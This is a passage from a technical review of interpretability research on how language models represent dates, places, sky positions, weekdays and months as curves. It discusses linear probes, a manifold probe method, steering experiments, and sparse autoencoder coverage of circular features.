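To complete "Bohemian Rhapsody came out in", a model has to recall the year from the song's title, because the year isn't in the text. It must also recall the location of a city or a star from its name. Linear probes recover dates and places fairly well, so a method built for curves is worth using here only if it can recover more than they do.

### Linear probes for space and time

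In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) collected six sets of names, each with a known location or date. The dated sets are historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. They ran Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on each name and fitted ridge probes to the residual stream at its last token to predict latitude and longitude or the date. The table gives R² on held-out names for probes fitted 60% of the way through the layers. The last column gives R² for a small neural network with 256 hidden units in place of the ridge probe.

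| Dataset | Names | Linear, 7B | Linear, 70B | Network, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

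Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Because the network did little better than the linear probe, and sometimes worse, Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models represent space and time linearly. By the rule for what a linear probe can read, the scores support a narrower claim, that the year and the coordinates are close to functions the encoding makes readable. The encoding could still be curved and make many other functions readable too.

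Gurnee and Tegmark also raised an objection to their own result. If the model had only a separate direction for each country and no map, a linear probe could still place every city at the centre of its country by weighting each country's direction by its latitude and longitude. To test this, they trained probes with one country's places left out, then used them to locate those places. The error for each place was the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so random guessing would average 0.5. In the 70B model, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probes put the omitted countries in roughly the right direction on the map but not in the right place, which Gurnee and Tegmark consider weak evidence for a real map.

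*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) gives more weight to the country explanation. The paper repeats the analysis with static vectors, which depend only on which words appear near each other in text. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an R² of 0.50–0.59 for coordinates and 0.42–0.57 for year of death. Vectors for the Wikipedia article on each place or person reached 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for year of death, compared with about 0.90 and 0.82 for Llama-2-7B on the same names. Llama's median error for places was also lower, at 758 km against 2,448 km. However, guessing the average location of each place's true country gives an R² of at least 0.96.

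Within a country, Llama's predicted latitudes correlated only about 0.35 with the true ones. Within a century, the correlation for year of death was 0.12. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, probes on every representation did worse than guessing the average. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, found a similar limit for dates in commercial text-embedding models. A direction fitted to early and late news articles ordered the days between them but didn't extend reliably to days outside that range.

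### How the Manifold Probe works

Modell's Manifold Probe learns both its weights and the function of the date they predict. It then searches for other readable functions, ranks them, and finds the direction in activation space for each.

Let zᵢ be the date of the i-th work and xᵢ the activation at the end of its title. The probe looks for a function f, weights w and a constant b that minimise

Σᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f ∫ f″(z)² dz

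The first term is small when the function of the date and the weighted sum of the activation agree across all the works. The second penalises large weights, as in ridge regression. The third penalises functions that bend sharply, because they could fit noise in the data. λ_w and λ_f set the strength of the penalties, and the method chooses them from the data. The function f must have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

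Alternating between two steps finds the minimum. The first step holds f fixed and fits w by ridge regression, with f(z) as the target. The second holds w fixed and fits f as a smooth curve through the probe's outputs plotted against the date. After each round, the method rescales f to a variance of 1. Modell proves that the rounds converge to the best solution under mild conditions.

The result is the most readable function, f₁. The method then finds f₂ by solving the same problem with the added condition that f₂ is uncorrelated with f₁, and it finds later functions in the same way. Modell scored each function by its R² on held-out works and continued until the scores stayed below zero.

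The last stage finds the directions. For each function f_k, least squares finds the vector u_k that minimises

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − u_k f_k(zᵢ) − c‖²

where c is a constant vector. So u_k is the average change in the activation when f_k rises by one. It usually differs from w_k, because the weights for reading a function also have to cancel out whatever else the activation contains. Adding up the pieces u_k f_k(z) gives the estimated curve φ(z).

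For the ten digits on a circle, an ordinary probe for the digit reaches an R² of only 0.63. With enough data, the Manifold Probe would find two functions with an R² near 1, equivalent to the cosine and sine of the digit's angle. It would also find the two directions that span the circle's plane.

### What it reads in Llama-2-7B

Modell applied the method to two of Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets, after filtering them to 29,503 dated works and 17,381 places in the mainland United States. Half of each set was used for training, so about 14,750 works and 8,700 places were available to fit 4,096 weights per function. Sample size matters because the method relies on having many more examples than dimensions.

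For dates, the most readable function at every layer was very close to the year itself, and its R² was almost the same as an ordinary probe's. A researcher who wants only the year therefore gains almost nothing from the new method.

The functions further down the list help separate individual decades. Modell combined the five most readable functions at layer 16 into new ones, each close to zero for most years. These new functions approximately separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. If the years lay on a straight line, a weighted sum with a cutoff could separate works before 1980 from later ones, but it couldn't pick out the 1980s alone. That takes a function that rises and then falls, and a weighted sum can produce one only if the years lie on a bent curve.

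These decade functions had an R² of only 0.34 to 0.44. Sharp boundaries would be surprising, because even the year itself can only be read imprecisely. Gurnee and Tegmark's score of 0.788 for the same model would correspond to a typical error of about nine years if the works were spread evenly over the 70 years.

For US places, the top function had a higher R² on held-out places than either latitude or longitude. This is partly due to the method, because latitude and longitude are among the candidates. Three functions were much more readable than the rest at every layer, which is more informative. A flat map has only two independent readable functions, so a third means the map bends into at least one more dimension. Karkada and colleagues also describe the maps in language models as curved sheets.

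Modell also mixed the top 32 spatial functions in the same way, and many of the results were large over a single state and small elsewhere. A later layer could therefore use one weighted sum to compute roughly whether a place is in one of these states. But as with countries, a function that is 1 in Texas and 0 elsewhere is a function of location, so the method would include it in the map even if the model had only learned "Texas" as a label. The assumption that the rest of the activation is independent of location is also doubtful, because states differ in their industries, place names and history.

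### Globes and seams

A flat map works well for one country but not for the whole Earth. On a globe of radius 1, a place with latitude φ and longitude λ has three coordinates:

x = cos φ cos λ, y = cos φ sin λ, z = sin φ

A linear probe needs all three coordinates to identify a place. Two weighted sums project the globe onto a flat disc, where its front and back halves overlap. For example, 40° north and 40° south on the same meridian have the same x and y. Fixed formulas convert the three coordinates to latitude, which is the angle whose sine is z, and longitude, which is the angle of the point (x, y).

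If a model encodes places on such a globe and nothing else, a single weighted sum can predict latitude almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.99 for places spread evenly over the surface. Longitude has the same problem as position around a ring. It jumps from 180° to −180° in the middle of the Pacific, while x, y and z change smoothly there. The best R² for longitude is therefore only 9/16, or about 0.56.

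On Earth, however, few places lie near the seam. For points on the equator from 120° west to 140° east, a linear probe on the globe can predict longitude with an R² of 0.92. Good scores for latitude and longitude therefore don't show that a model uses a flat map.

jacob_drori (2024), in the blog post *There is a globe in your LLM*, trained linear probes for x, y and z on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using about 33,000 of Gurnee and Tegmark's landmarks. On held-out landmarks, the average straight-line distance through the Earth between the true and predicted positions was 535 miles. Linear probes on the same model also recovered latitude and longitude, so both kinds of map are readable, and the post doesn't test which one better describes the activations.

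Feuerstein and colleagues looked for signs of a loop by dividing populated places into three stretches of longitude and ranking the places in each along a direction in the embedding space. The stretch from Tokyo to Manhattan crosses the seam at 180° longitude, yet its ranking was the most accurate of the three, with a correlation of 0.93 between predicted and true order. We would expect this from a loop, but accurate rankings within each stretch don't establish that the stretches join up.

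### The night sky

The sky is a better test than the Earth because stars and constellations surround us on all sides, while few places lie in the ocean where the edges of a world map meet. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026) tests seven open models, with 32 to 235 billion parameters, on the 85 brightest stars, all 88 official constellations, and 15 other objects, such as the Andromeda Galaxy. Berdnikov and Liokumovich inserted each name into 25 unfinished sentences about its neighbours in the sky, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and ran the sentences through each model.

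At each layer, they took the activation at the last token of the sentence and kept only the first few principal components, usually four or eight. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the object's three coordinates on a sphere from these components. To test it, they left out all the sentences about one object, fitted the regression to the other 187, and predicted the missing object's position.

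At the best layers of six of the seven models, R² was 65–85% and the median error was 12° to 21°. Random guessing would give a median error of 90°. A typical constellation has a radius of 10° to 15°, so the predictions were usually off by about the size of a constellation. Eight components were enough to predict position, so position also accounts for a good deal of the variation in these activations. Kutluozen and colleagues are concerned with different cases, in which a probe reads a quantity from directions that carry little of the variance.

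Other features of the design make the scores look better. Berdnikov and Liokumovich began with more varied sentences and kept the types that gave better results. With general sentences, such as "X is known for", the sphere almost disappeared from the top eight components and was weak even in the top 32. When one star is held out for testing, closely associated objects stay in the training data, so a probe tested on Betelgeuse has already been trained on Orion.

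The sentences themselves may explain the sphere. A model about to name a neighbouring constellation should already hold some information about that name at the last token. Objects in the same part of the sky share neighbours, so the expected answers alone might arrange the objects on a sphere. Berdnikov and Liokumovich ask how far word statistics of the kind studied by Karkada and colleagues could explain their result.

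Astronomers usually record positions as *right ascension* and *declination*, the sky's equivalents of longitude and latitude, so a model might have learned a flat chart instead. On such a chart, two stars on the celestial equator at right ascensions of 1° and 359° would be at opposite edges, although they are only 2° apart in the sky. To check, Berdnikov and Liokumovich modelled the squared distance between the average activations for two objects as

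β₁(Δx)² + β₂(Δy)² + β₃(Δz)² + β₄(ΔRA)² + β₅(ΔDec)²

where Δ is the difference between the two objects, RA is right ascension and Dec is declination. The first three terms describe a sphere and the last two a flat chart. Declination and its sine, z, are too similar to separate, so the test depends on the other terms. The coefficient for right ascension was zero or negative, while x and y contributed clearly. This counts against the flat chart, at least in the top eight components.

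The researchers also checked whether the models had a three-dimensional map that included the distances to the stars. A star's distance from the centre of the sphere had no consistent relationship with its real distance from Earth. Distance from the centre depended more on the type of object, with constellations further out than stars.

The seventh model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, showed much less of the sphere. Its training used a special conversation format, so Berdnikov and Liokumovich repeated the test with the sentences in that format, but the scores fell further. Yet when they asked it directly for coordinates and let it reason first, it located over 70% of the objects to within 1°. The model clearly had the information, even though they couldn't find a sphere with the probe. The other reasoning models were similarly accurate when asked directly, so their answers can't come from the rough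 sphere alone.

### Interventions on dates and places

The results for the sky, the globe and the map of US states show only that probes can read positions from the activations. For dates, and to a lesser extent for places, researchers have also changed the activations and observed the effect on the output.

Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in Llama-2-7B whose input weights resembled a probe's direction for time. Its activity had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model sentences about a famous song, film and book that each ended with "was written in 19", and found that changing only this neuron's value could change the predicted decade in all three. They also switched off single neurons that respond to location. Switching off one of them made the model worse at predicting the word "Europe" in a sentence about Mount Etna being one of the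 continent's tallest active volcanoes. These tests show that the neurons affect predictions in some contexts, but the published examples are the ones with the largest effects.

Heinzerling and Inui's edits along fitted directions, described earlier for Karl Popper's birth year, also covered places. For 100 held-out people, the average rank correlation between the size of the edit and the birth year that Llama 2 13B gave was 0.84. For longitude it was only 0.55, and Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the model encodes longitude less well. The low correlation could also arise if the model represents places on a globe, because a straight step that moves a place east on one side would move it west on the other. But the correlation for population was also low, at 0.65, and population doesn't wrap around as longitude does. The edits also weren't specific to one attribute. Editing along the birth-year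 direction shifted the year of death that the model gave, with a correlation of 0.68, though some of that shift is reasonable because people born later usually die later.

Modell tested the date curve itself on 1,400 works, 200 from each decade. At the last token of each title, the intervention added a multiple of the curve's point for a target year:

x → x + 100 φ(z)

Here φ(z) uses only the three most readable functions. Modell repeated this for 70 target years at each of the model's 32 layers and measured the probability that the model would complete a sentence about the release date with a year within two years of the target.

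The intervention worked best at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on the decade of the work. Its effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20, probably because the model had already copied the date from the title to later tokens. A probe can still read the date functions about as well in the later layers as in the middle ones, so probing alone would not show that changing them there has no effect.

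Modell claims only "some success" at moving the model's answer to a chosen year, and the results varied considerably with the target year. The model still almost always answered with a year, except when the target was in the 1950s, so the intervention seldom disrupted the sentence as a whole.

As with the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, this is causal evidence that the model uses the space containing the curve. It does not show that the bends matter, because Modell compared the results with unaltered runs and not with steering along the year's direction alone. The factor of 100 also pushes the activation far beyond the curve, where no real date lies. A more direct test would replace the title's original date with another point on the curve and compare the result with an equally large step along a straight line.

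## Weekdays and months: whether the circle is used and whether it is continuous

The circle formed by the days of the week is one of the most heavily tested curves in language models, and researchers have compared steps along it with steps along a straight line. Their experiments have led to disagreement about whether a model counts forward through days or months by moving around the circle, and whether a point on the circle between two days, such as Tuesday and Wednesday, represents anything.

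### How the circles came to light

Engels and colleagues found the circles without looking specifically for days or months. They started from the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders, in which several entries tend to share a curve. Entries that cover the same circle lie in one plane, and entries for neighbouring parts of the circle have similar directions. So Engels and colleagues grouped entries with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results with PCA.

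In GPT-2 small, the days of the week lie in order around a circle in one group, and the months and the years of the twentieth century do the same in two others. Mistral 7B also has circles for days and months. The researchers picked these groups out by eye, but a score for how hard a group is to split into simpler features also ranked them highly. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. The circles usually appear in the second and third principal components. The first component measures how strongly the group is active, which sets the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

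### Interventions on the starting day

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B completed 31 of 49 weekday prompts and 125 of 144 month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B completed 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give, so a model can have the circles and still be unable to do this arithmetic.

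At the token for the starting day, researchers fitted a circular probe to the first five principal components and moved the activation's point on the circle to another day's position. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts, so only the two circle coordinates indicated a particular day. In the early layers, this changed the scores of the possible answers almost as much as patching in the whole activation from a prompt with the other day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt.

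They also tried points that don't correspond to any day, at many angles and distances from the centre. In layer 5 of Mistral, the model's answer depended mainly on the angle.

The plane from clustering worked nearly as well as the fitted one. With the plane from layer 8, the intended answer's score exceeded the original answer's by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the fitted circle. When the researchers applied both to layer 6, the clustered plane still gave a lead of 2.32, while the fitted circle had almost no effect. Clustering evidently found a plane that stays much the same from layer to layer.

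Engels and colleagues concluded that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. But their interventions change the starting day before the model has added anything to it. The results show that later layers read the starting day from the plane containing the circle, but the model could then work out the answer without computing on the circle.

### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months without using a circle of period 12. To find the month six months after August, the eighth month, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the same base-10 circles that it uses for ordinary addition, then converts 14 to February.

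The model's errors had already suggested this. On a circle, adding four months is the same rotation from November as from January, so the two questions should be equally easy. The table gives the model's accuracy for sums that fall in the first cycle (up to 12 for months), the second and the third.

| Task | First cycle | Second cycle | Third cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68% | 31% |
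| Weekdays | 95% | 88% | 25% |
| Hours (24-hour clock) | 100% | 81% | 18% |

Larger sums also tend to involve longer intervals, which are probably rarer in text, so these figures alone don't rule out a rotation.

Feucht and colleagues searched for where the model combines its two inputs. They used distributed alignment search, the method used to find the comparison directions in Qwen2.5-7B, with subspaces of up to 16 dimensions. At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the interval separately. Just after the MLP, swapping the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, but they could swap the answer. The same change happened at the same place for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition.

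They then patched between tasks. Copying the answer subspace from "6+8=" into a months prompt should make the model answer February, whatever the correct answer to that prompt is. At layer 18, these patches succeeded at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, they succeeded about as often as the model answers comparable questions correctly without patching.

When the researchers patched in the other direction, copying the subspace from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model answered 14, the sum of 6 and 8, or sometimes 114. Over 60% of the patches from months prompts gave the expected sum or that sum plus 100, and none made a month more likely. The patches also distinguished sums of 3 and 15, although both correspond to March. Even when the model had answered a months question wrongly, the patch produced the correct sum 63% of the time. Many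 of its errors therefore arise when it converts the sum into a month. The researchers had fitted the subspaces for each task separately, so the fitting could not have learned a translation between months and numbers.

Probes for the month and weekday circles gave a matching result. They found the circle at the token for the starting day or month in every layer tested. At the last token, they reliably found a circle for the answer only from layers 22–25, although the answer itself was already there after layer 18. The probes used only the first five principal components, so they could have missed a fainter circle at layer 18.

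The researchers could also steer the calendar answers with probes trained only on ordinary sums. In "What is four months after March?", the sum is 3 + 4 = 7, so moving the activation's point on each base-10 circle from the position of 7 to that of 6 should make the model answer June instead of July. This worked well on average for months, weekdays and hours, though it mostly failed for "three months after January" and mostly succeeded for "seven months after January". It also required the tenfold enlargement of the circles mentioned earlier.

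The 28 addition neurons in layer 18 provide the most specific evidence. When Feucht and colleagues selected neurons separately for each calendar task, they found 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one were among the 28. The table shows what happens, for intervals of up to one cycle, when they switch off either the 28 neurons or all the other neurons in that layer's MLP.

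| Task | Unchanged | 28 neurons off | All others off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

Accuracy stays well above guessing without the 28 neurons, so the model has some other way to reach part of the answers.

The account is least clear for weekdays, which have no standard numbering. Patches from weekdays into addition gave numbers four higher than expected if Monday were 1. Steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which doesn't agree with the first result. The researchers say the neurons matter for weekdays but that they don't understand how the model numbers the days. They also did not study how it converts a sum into a month, or whether it counts backwards in the same way.

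### How far the two results conflict

Engels and colleagues intervened on the token for the starting day, before the model copied the day forward. Feucht and colleagues studied the last token, where the model combines the day with the interval. Both sets of results can be true of the same model if the circle stores an input and a different mechanism does the calculation. For example, the model would read "August" from the circle of months, convert it to an 8 on the base-10 circles, add 6, and convert the sum back to a month.

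The stronger conclusion, that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation, doesn't hold for Llama-3.1-8B. It may still hold for Mistral 7B, which Feucht and colleagues did not test. The interventions of Engels and colleagues can't show whether the conclusion is true, because a model that rotates the starting day would respond to them in the same way as one that only looks it up.

Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, looked for machinery that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shares across nine tasks with a cyclic order, including months, weekdays, musical notes and chess files. Each task asked for the item one or two steps forward or back. The model did seven of the tasks well enough to study, and each of these had a circle that also appeared with new prompt wordings. For each of the seven, Desai and Pendharkar then searched one layer's MLP for a small set of neurons that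 could reproduce most of that layer's contribution to the task.

In the main experiment, the researchers gave the model a prompt from one task, such as months, and switched off the neurons they had found for another, such as weekdays. This reduced the correct month's lead over the other months. They then set the same neurons to their values on a weekday prompt that starts at about the same point in its cycle. This restored more of the lead when the two prompts asked for the same step than when they asked for different steps. The difference averaged 0.65 over 42 pairs of tasks, on a scale where 1 means restoring the whole lead.

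Both kinds of weekday prompt involve a circle, so the presence of a circle doesn't determine whether the patch works. Part of the difference is unsurprising, since values from a "two days later" prompt should push the model towards the wrong month. When the neuron sets for different tasks were compared, a median of only 12% of the combined neurons were in both sets. But switching off the weekday neurons and refilling them made a difference on the months task, so they evidently affect that task too, and the tasks may share more machinery than the overlap suggests. The neuron sets are also somewhat unreliable, because only three of the seven still met the researchers' threshold on new prompts. Desai and Pendharkar didn't test whether Qwen adds in base 10.

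### Steering around the circle

Engels and colleagues had only seven days to fit the circle to, so they tested whether intermediate times would fall between the points for those days. They gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the activations at layer 30. The early version lay slightly towards Sunday and the late version slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented time continuously.

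Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, used steering to test the gaps between weekdays. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and took the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations from questions with the same correct answer and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 successive points between two days, either along the curve or along a straight line.

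Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and Thursday. Along the straight line, it tended to jump between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle, words other than weekdays together sometimes had more probability than any single day. The researchers also measured how far the model's predictions were from those it makes without intervention. Summed over the path, this distance for weekdays was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. Months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages gave similar ratios.

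If the seven days lay on a flat ring and the model named the nearest one, even a straight path from Monday to Thursday would cross the areas nearest to Tuesday and Wednesday. Jumps that skip those days suggest that the ring bends through more than two dimensions, as the weekday ring in Mistral does.

Wurgaft and colleagues then reversed the experiment by choosing a gradual sequence of predictions from one day to another and searching for activations that would produce it. These activations followed the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. They conclude that steering should follow the geometry of the representation.

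Some of the curve's advantage comes from how it was built. It passes exactly through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the model should output those days along the way even if the points between them represent nothing. In addition, steering along the curve replaced only the first 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, while straight-line steering replaced the whole activation. That difference could have made the straight path's predictions less natural for reasons unrelated to curvature.

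### Seven separate states

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, argue that the days are seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and steered much earlier, at layer 2, changing the activation at the weekday in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." When they moved this activation around the fitted ring in equal steps, the model's predictions at the end of the sentence barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days.

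Gupta and colleagues also measured how much a very small change at layer 2 alters the activation at layer 28. In Llama, changes along the ring had 3.7 times as much effect at points between days as at the days themselves. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B but only 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. The areas of low sensitivity extend inwards and outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier work had found that activations from real text tend to lie where small changes have little effect, so they take these seven areas as a sign that only the days are normal states for the model. They acknowledge that nobody has shown low sensitivity to be a reliable sign of a normal state.

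More direct evidence comes from testing whether times of day fill the gaps between days. Sentences such as "It was 7 pm on Monday" produced the same shifts that Engels and colleagues found, with early hours nearer the previous day and late hours nearer the next. But the largest shift was 6.3°, and neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. If the ring represented time continuously, the last hours of a day should lie almost halfway to the next day, a shift of about 26° on an evenly spaced ring. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

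The model represents the hour almost entirely outside the plane of the ring. In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the weekday's activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step along the direction that separates late from early hours, with its component along the ring removed, moved the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier.

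When a sentence was uncertain between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Wednesday, her flight leaves", the activations at its end stayed near the spoke of one day or the other rather than filling the gap between them. They moved towards the centre of the ring as the sentence became less certain, and were 21–27% closer to it when the sentence gave both days equal weight than when it was certain. For neighbouring days, the activations near the two spokes were too close together to separate cleanly.

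Gupta and colleagues took 32,799 passages of web text that end in a weekday. In the plane of the ring, activations for the same day were widely scattered, typically 0.65 radii from their average. Neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart, so many activations fell in the gaps between them. To find out why, the researchers replaced the last word of each passage with each of the seven days. The earlier words mostly shifted all seven activations together. When the researchers subtracted each passage's average over its seven versions, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii and the activations formed seven distinct clusters.

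The gaps between the days are therefore empty only after correcting for how the rest of the passage affects all seven days. A later layer that read a fixed position in the plane would still receive many activations that lie between the days. But their positions would mostly reflect the passage's other words, not a time between Monday and Tuesday.

### Why the layer matters

Wurgaft and colleagues steered the answer at layer 28, while Gupta and colleagues steered the weekday in the prompt at layer 2. Using the questions from Wurgaft and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues found that predictions changed in steps when they steered the weekday token at layer 2 and smoothly when they steered the last token at layer 28.

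We would expect smooth change close to the output, whether or not the points between the days have a meaning. Suppose the score for Wednesday minus the score for Tuesday, s, rises evenly from −4 to 4 as the activation moves from Tuesday to Wednesday. If we ignore all other words, the probability of Wednesday is 1/(1 + e^−s). The second row of the table shows the result if intermediate layers first multiply s by five.

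| Share of the way to Wednesday | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of Wednesday | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| With the difference multiplied by five | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

A path between "piano" and "Tuesday" would produce the same first row, so that row isn't evidence that the model represents something halfway between the endpoints. Steering at layer 2 reveals more about how the model treats intermediate points, because the 26 layers between the intervention and the measurement can amplify or suppress a difference.

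The experiments also change different tokens, and the effect of the token can't be separated from the effect of the layer. At layer 2, the last token doesn't yet contain the answer, and by layer 22, changing the weekday token no longer affects the answer. The curve at the last token represents the model's answer, so a point between two answers could reasonably represent uncertainty between them. The tests with time of day and web text don't rule this out, because they concern the weekday as an input.

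Manifold steering can therefore be a good way to control the model's answers even if only seven points on the weekday ring are meaningful. But the late-layer results don't support the claim that the model represents the weekday as a continuous quantity.

### A quantity that really is continuous

Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are an unfavourable case for continuity because there are only seven. A better case is the mean of a list of numbers, which can take any value. Sarfati and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-1B represents the mean it infers from such a list along a curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution the numbers came from, so its activations must contain an estimate of the mean.

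Without steering, real inputs produce activations all along this curve. For example, a list with a mean of 350 gives activations between those for 300 and 400. The weight vectors of the classifier described earlier also vary smoothly with the mean. Sarfati and colleagues estimated the vector for 350 from the vectors for other means, and the estimate closely resembled the trained one. They argue that a classifier for unrelated categories, such as cats, dogs and horses, would not behave like this, because no category lies between the others.

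Steering the activations for a mean of 300 towards those for 700 in a straight line did move the predicted mean to 500, but it also made the predicted numbers much more spread out. Along the curve, their standard deviation stayed close to the original 100. An equal mixture of the two original distributions would have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of

√(100² + 200²) ≈ 224

so the straight path may give something closer to a blend of two beliefs than to a belief in the value between them. However, this experiment changed the last layer, where smooth results are weak evidence. The case for continuity rests mainly on the real lists that produce intermediate activations.

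Even here, the model doesn't always move along the curve. When the numbers in a list switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predictions became much more spread out and took about 300 more numbers to narrow again. Meanwhile, the activations left the curve for a region of greater uncertainty. A model can therefore change its estimate without passing through confident estimates of every value in between.

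### When a point between two values has a meaning

These studies suggest several tests that a curve should pass before researchers read the points between known values as intermediate values.

If the curve is continuous, inputs with intermediate values should produce activations in the gaps, in the right order, and these shifts should be larger than those caused by unrelated changes in wording. Lists of numbers with different means do produce activations in the gaps in the right order. On the weekday ring, changing the time of day shifts activations no more than unrelated changes in wording do.

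The curve should predict values that the researchers left out of the fit. A smooth curve can pass through any seven points, so a good fit to those points is no evidence about the space between them. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their number helix without numbers ending in 3, and it still placed those numbers roughly where they belonged.

A small step along the curve, made well before the output, should change behaviour that depends on the intermediate value, and by about the right amount. For weekdays, that behaviour was the predicted hour, which hardly changed. The test also needs an equally large step off the curve for comparison, because the step outside the weekday ring did change the hour. Both steps should replace the same part of the activation. Modell's steering by release year lacked this comparison, so it doesn't settle the question for dates.

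Months would be a fairer test of continuity than weekdays, because a date such as 15 February falls naturally between 1 February and 1 March, and text contains many such dates. Researchers could check whether these dates fill the gaps between months on Llama's or Mistral's circle, and whether moving a month's representation partway toward the next month's at an early layer changes the day of the month that the model predicts.

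## Finding curves without naming the quantity first, and what a null result shows

To train a probe, a researcher has to name a quantity and label the inputs with its values. If the probe fails, the model may still represent a related quantity that nobody thought to name, as Gurnee and colleagues found when they probed Claude 3.5 Haiku for a mixture of line position and line width. Methods that start from unlabelled activations can suggest what to probe for. They provide much weaker evidence that a quantity is absent, because they miss some curves and break others into pieces.

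### How a dictionary covers a circle

Each entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary has a fixed direction and an activity, which can't be negative. Take the earlier circle of ten digits, with the digit n at the angle 36°n, and four entries pointing at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Let the activity of the entry at angle a be

max(0, cos(36°n − a))

These entries rebuild all ten digits exactly, with at most two of them active at once:

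| Entry | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 270° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

No entry's activity equals the digit. The entry at 270° comes closest, with an R² of 0.67, but it is equally active for 6 and 9 and inactive from 0 to 5. Someone who inspected only this entry might label it "large digits" and miss the circle.

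A weighted sum of all four activities predicts the digit with an R² of 0.76, compared with 0.63 for a linear probe on the activation. The gain comes from the nonlinear step of setting negative values to zero. A linear probe on dictionary activities is therefore more flexible than one on activations.

Four entries are enough to reconstruct a circle, but adding more lowers the training loss of many autoencoders, because that loss includes a penalty on total activity. For a point halfway between two neighbouring entries, the activities add up to 1.41 with four entries around the circle, 1.08 with eight and 1.01 with 24. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders of these three sizes on a circle. Each entry covered one arc, and the loss fell slightly as the arcs got shorter.

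Common curves could use up autoencoder entries that would otherwise represent rarer features. In one simulation, an autoencoder with 100 million entries found only 3 million features because a single common manifold used most of the remaining entries. It is not known whether this happens in practice. But when the points of a toy manifold also varied in their distance from the origin, adding entries soon stopped improving the autoencoders. The weekday feature in GPT-2 varies in this way.

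### Whether trained dictionaries capture curves

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a dictionary can cover a curve. In *capture*, a small fixed group of entries spans the subspace containing the curve and reconstructs every point on the curve. In *shattering*, each entry covers its own stretch of the curve, and entries for different stretches are rarely active together. In *dilution*, many overlapping entries cover each stretch, and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

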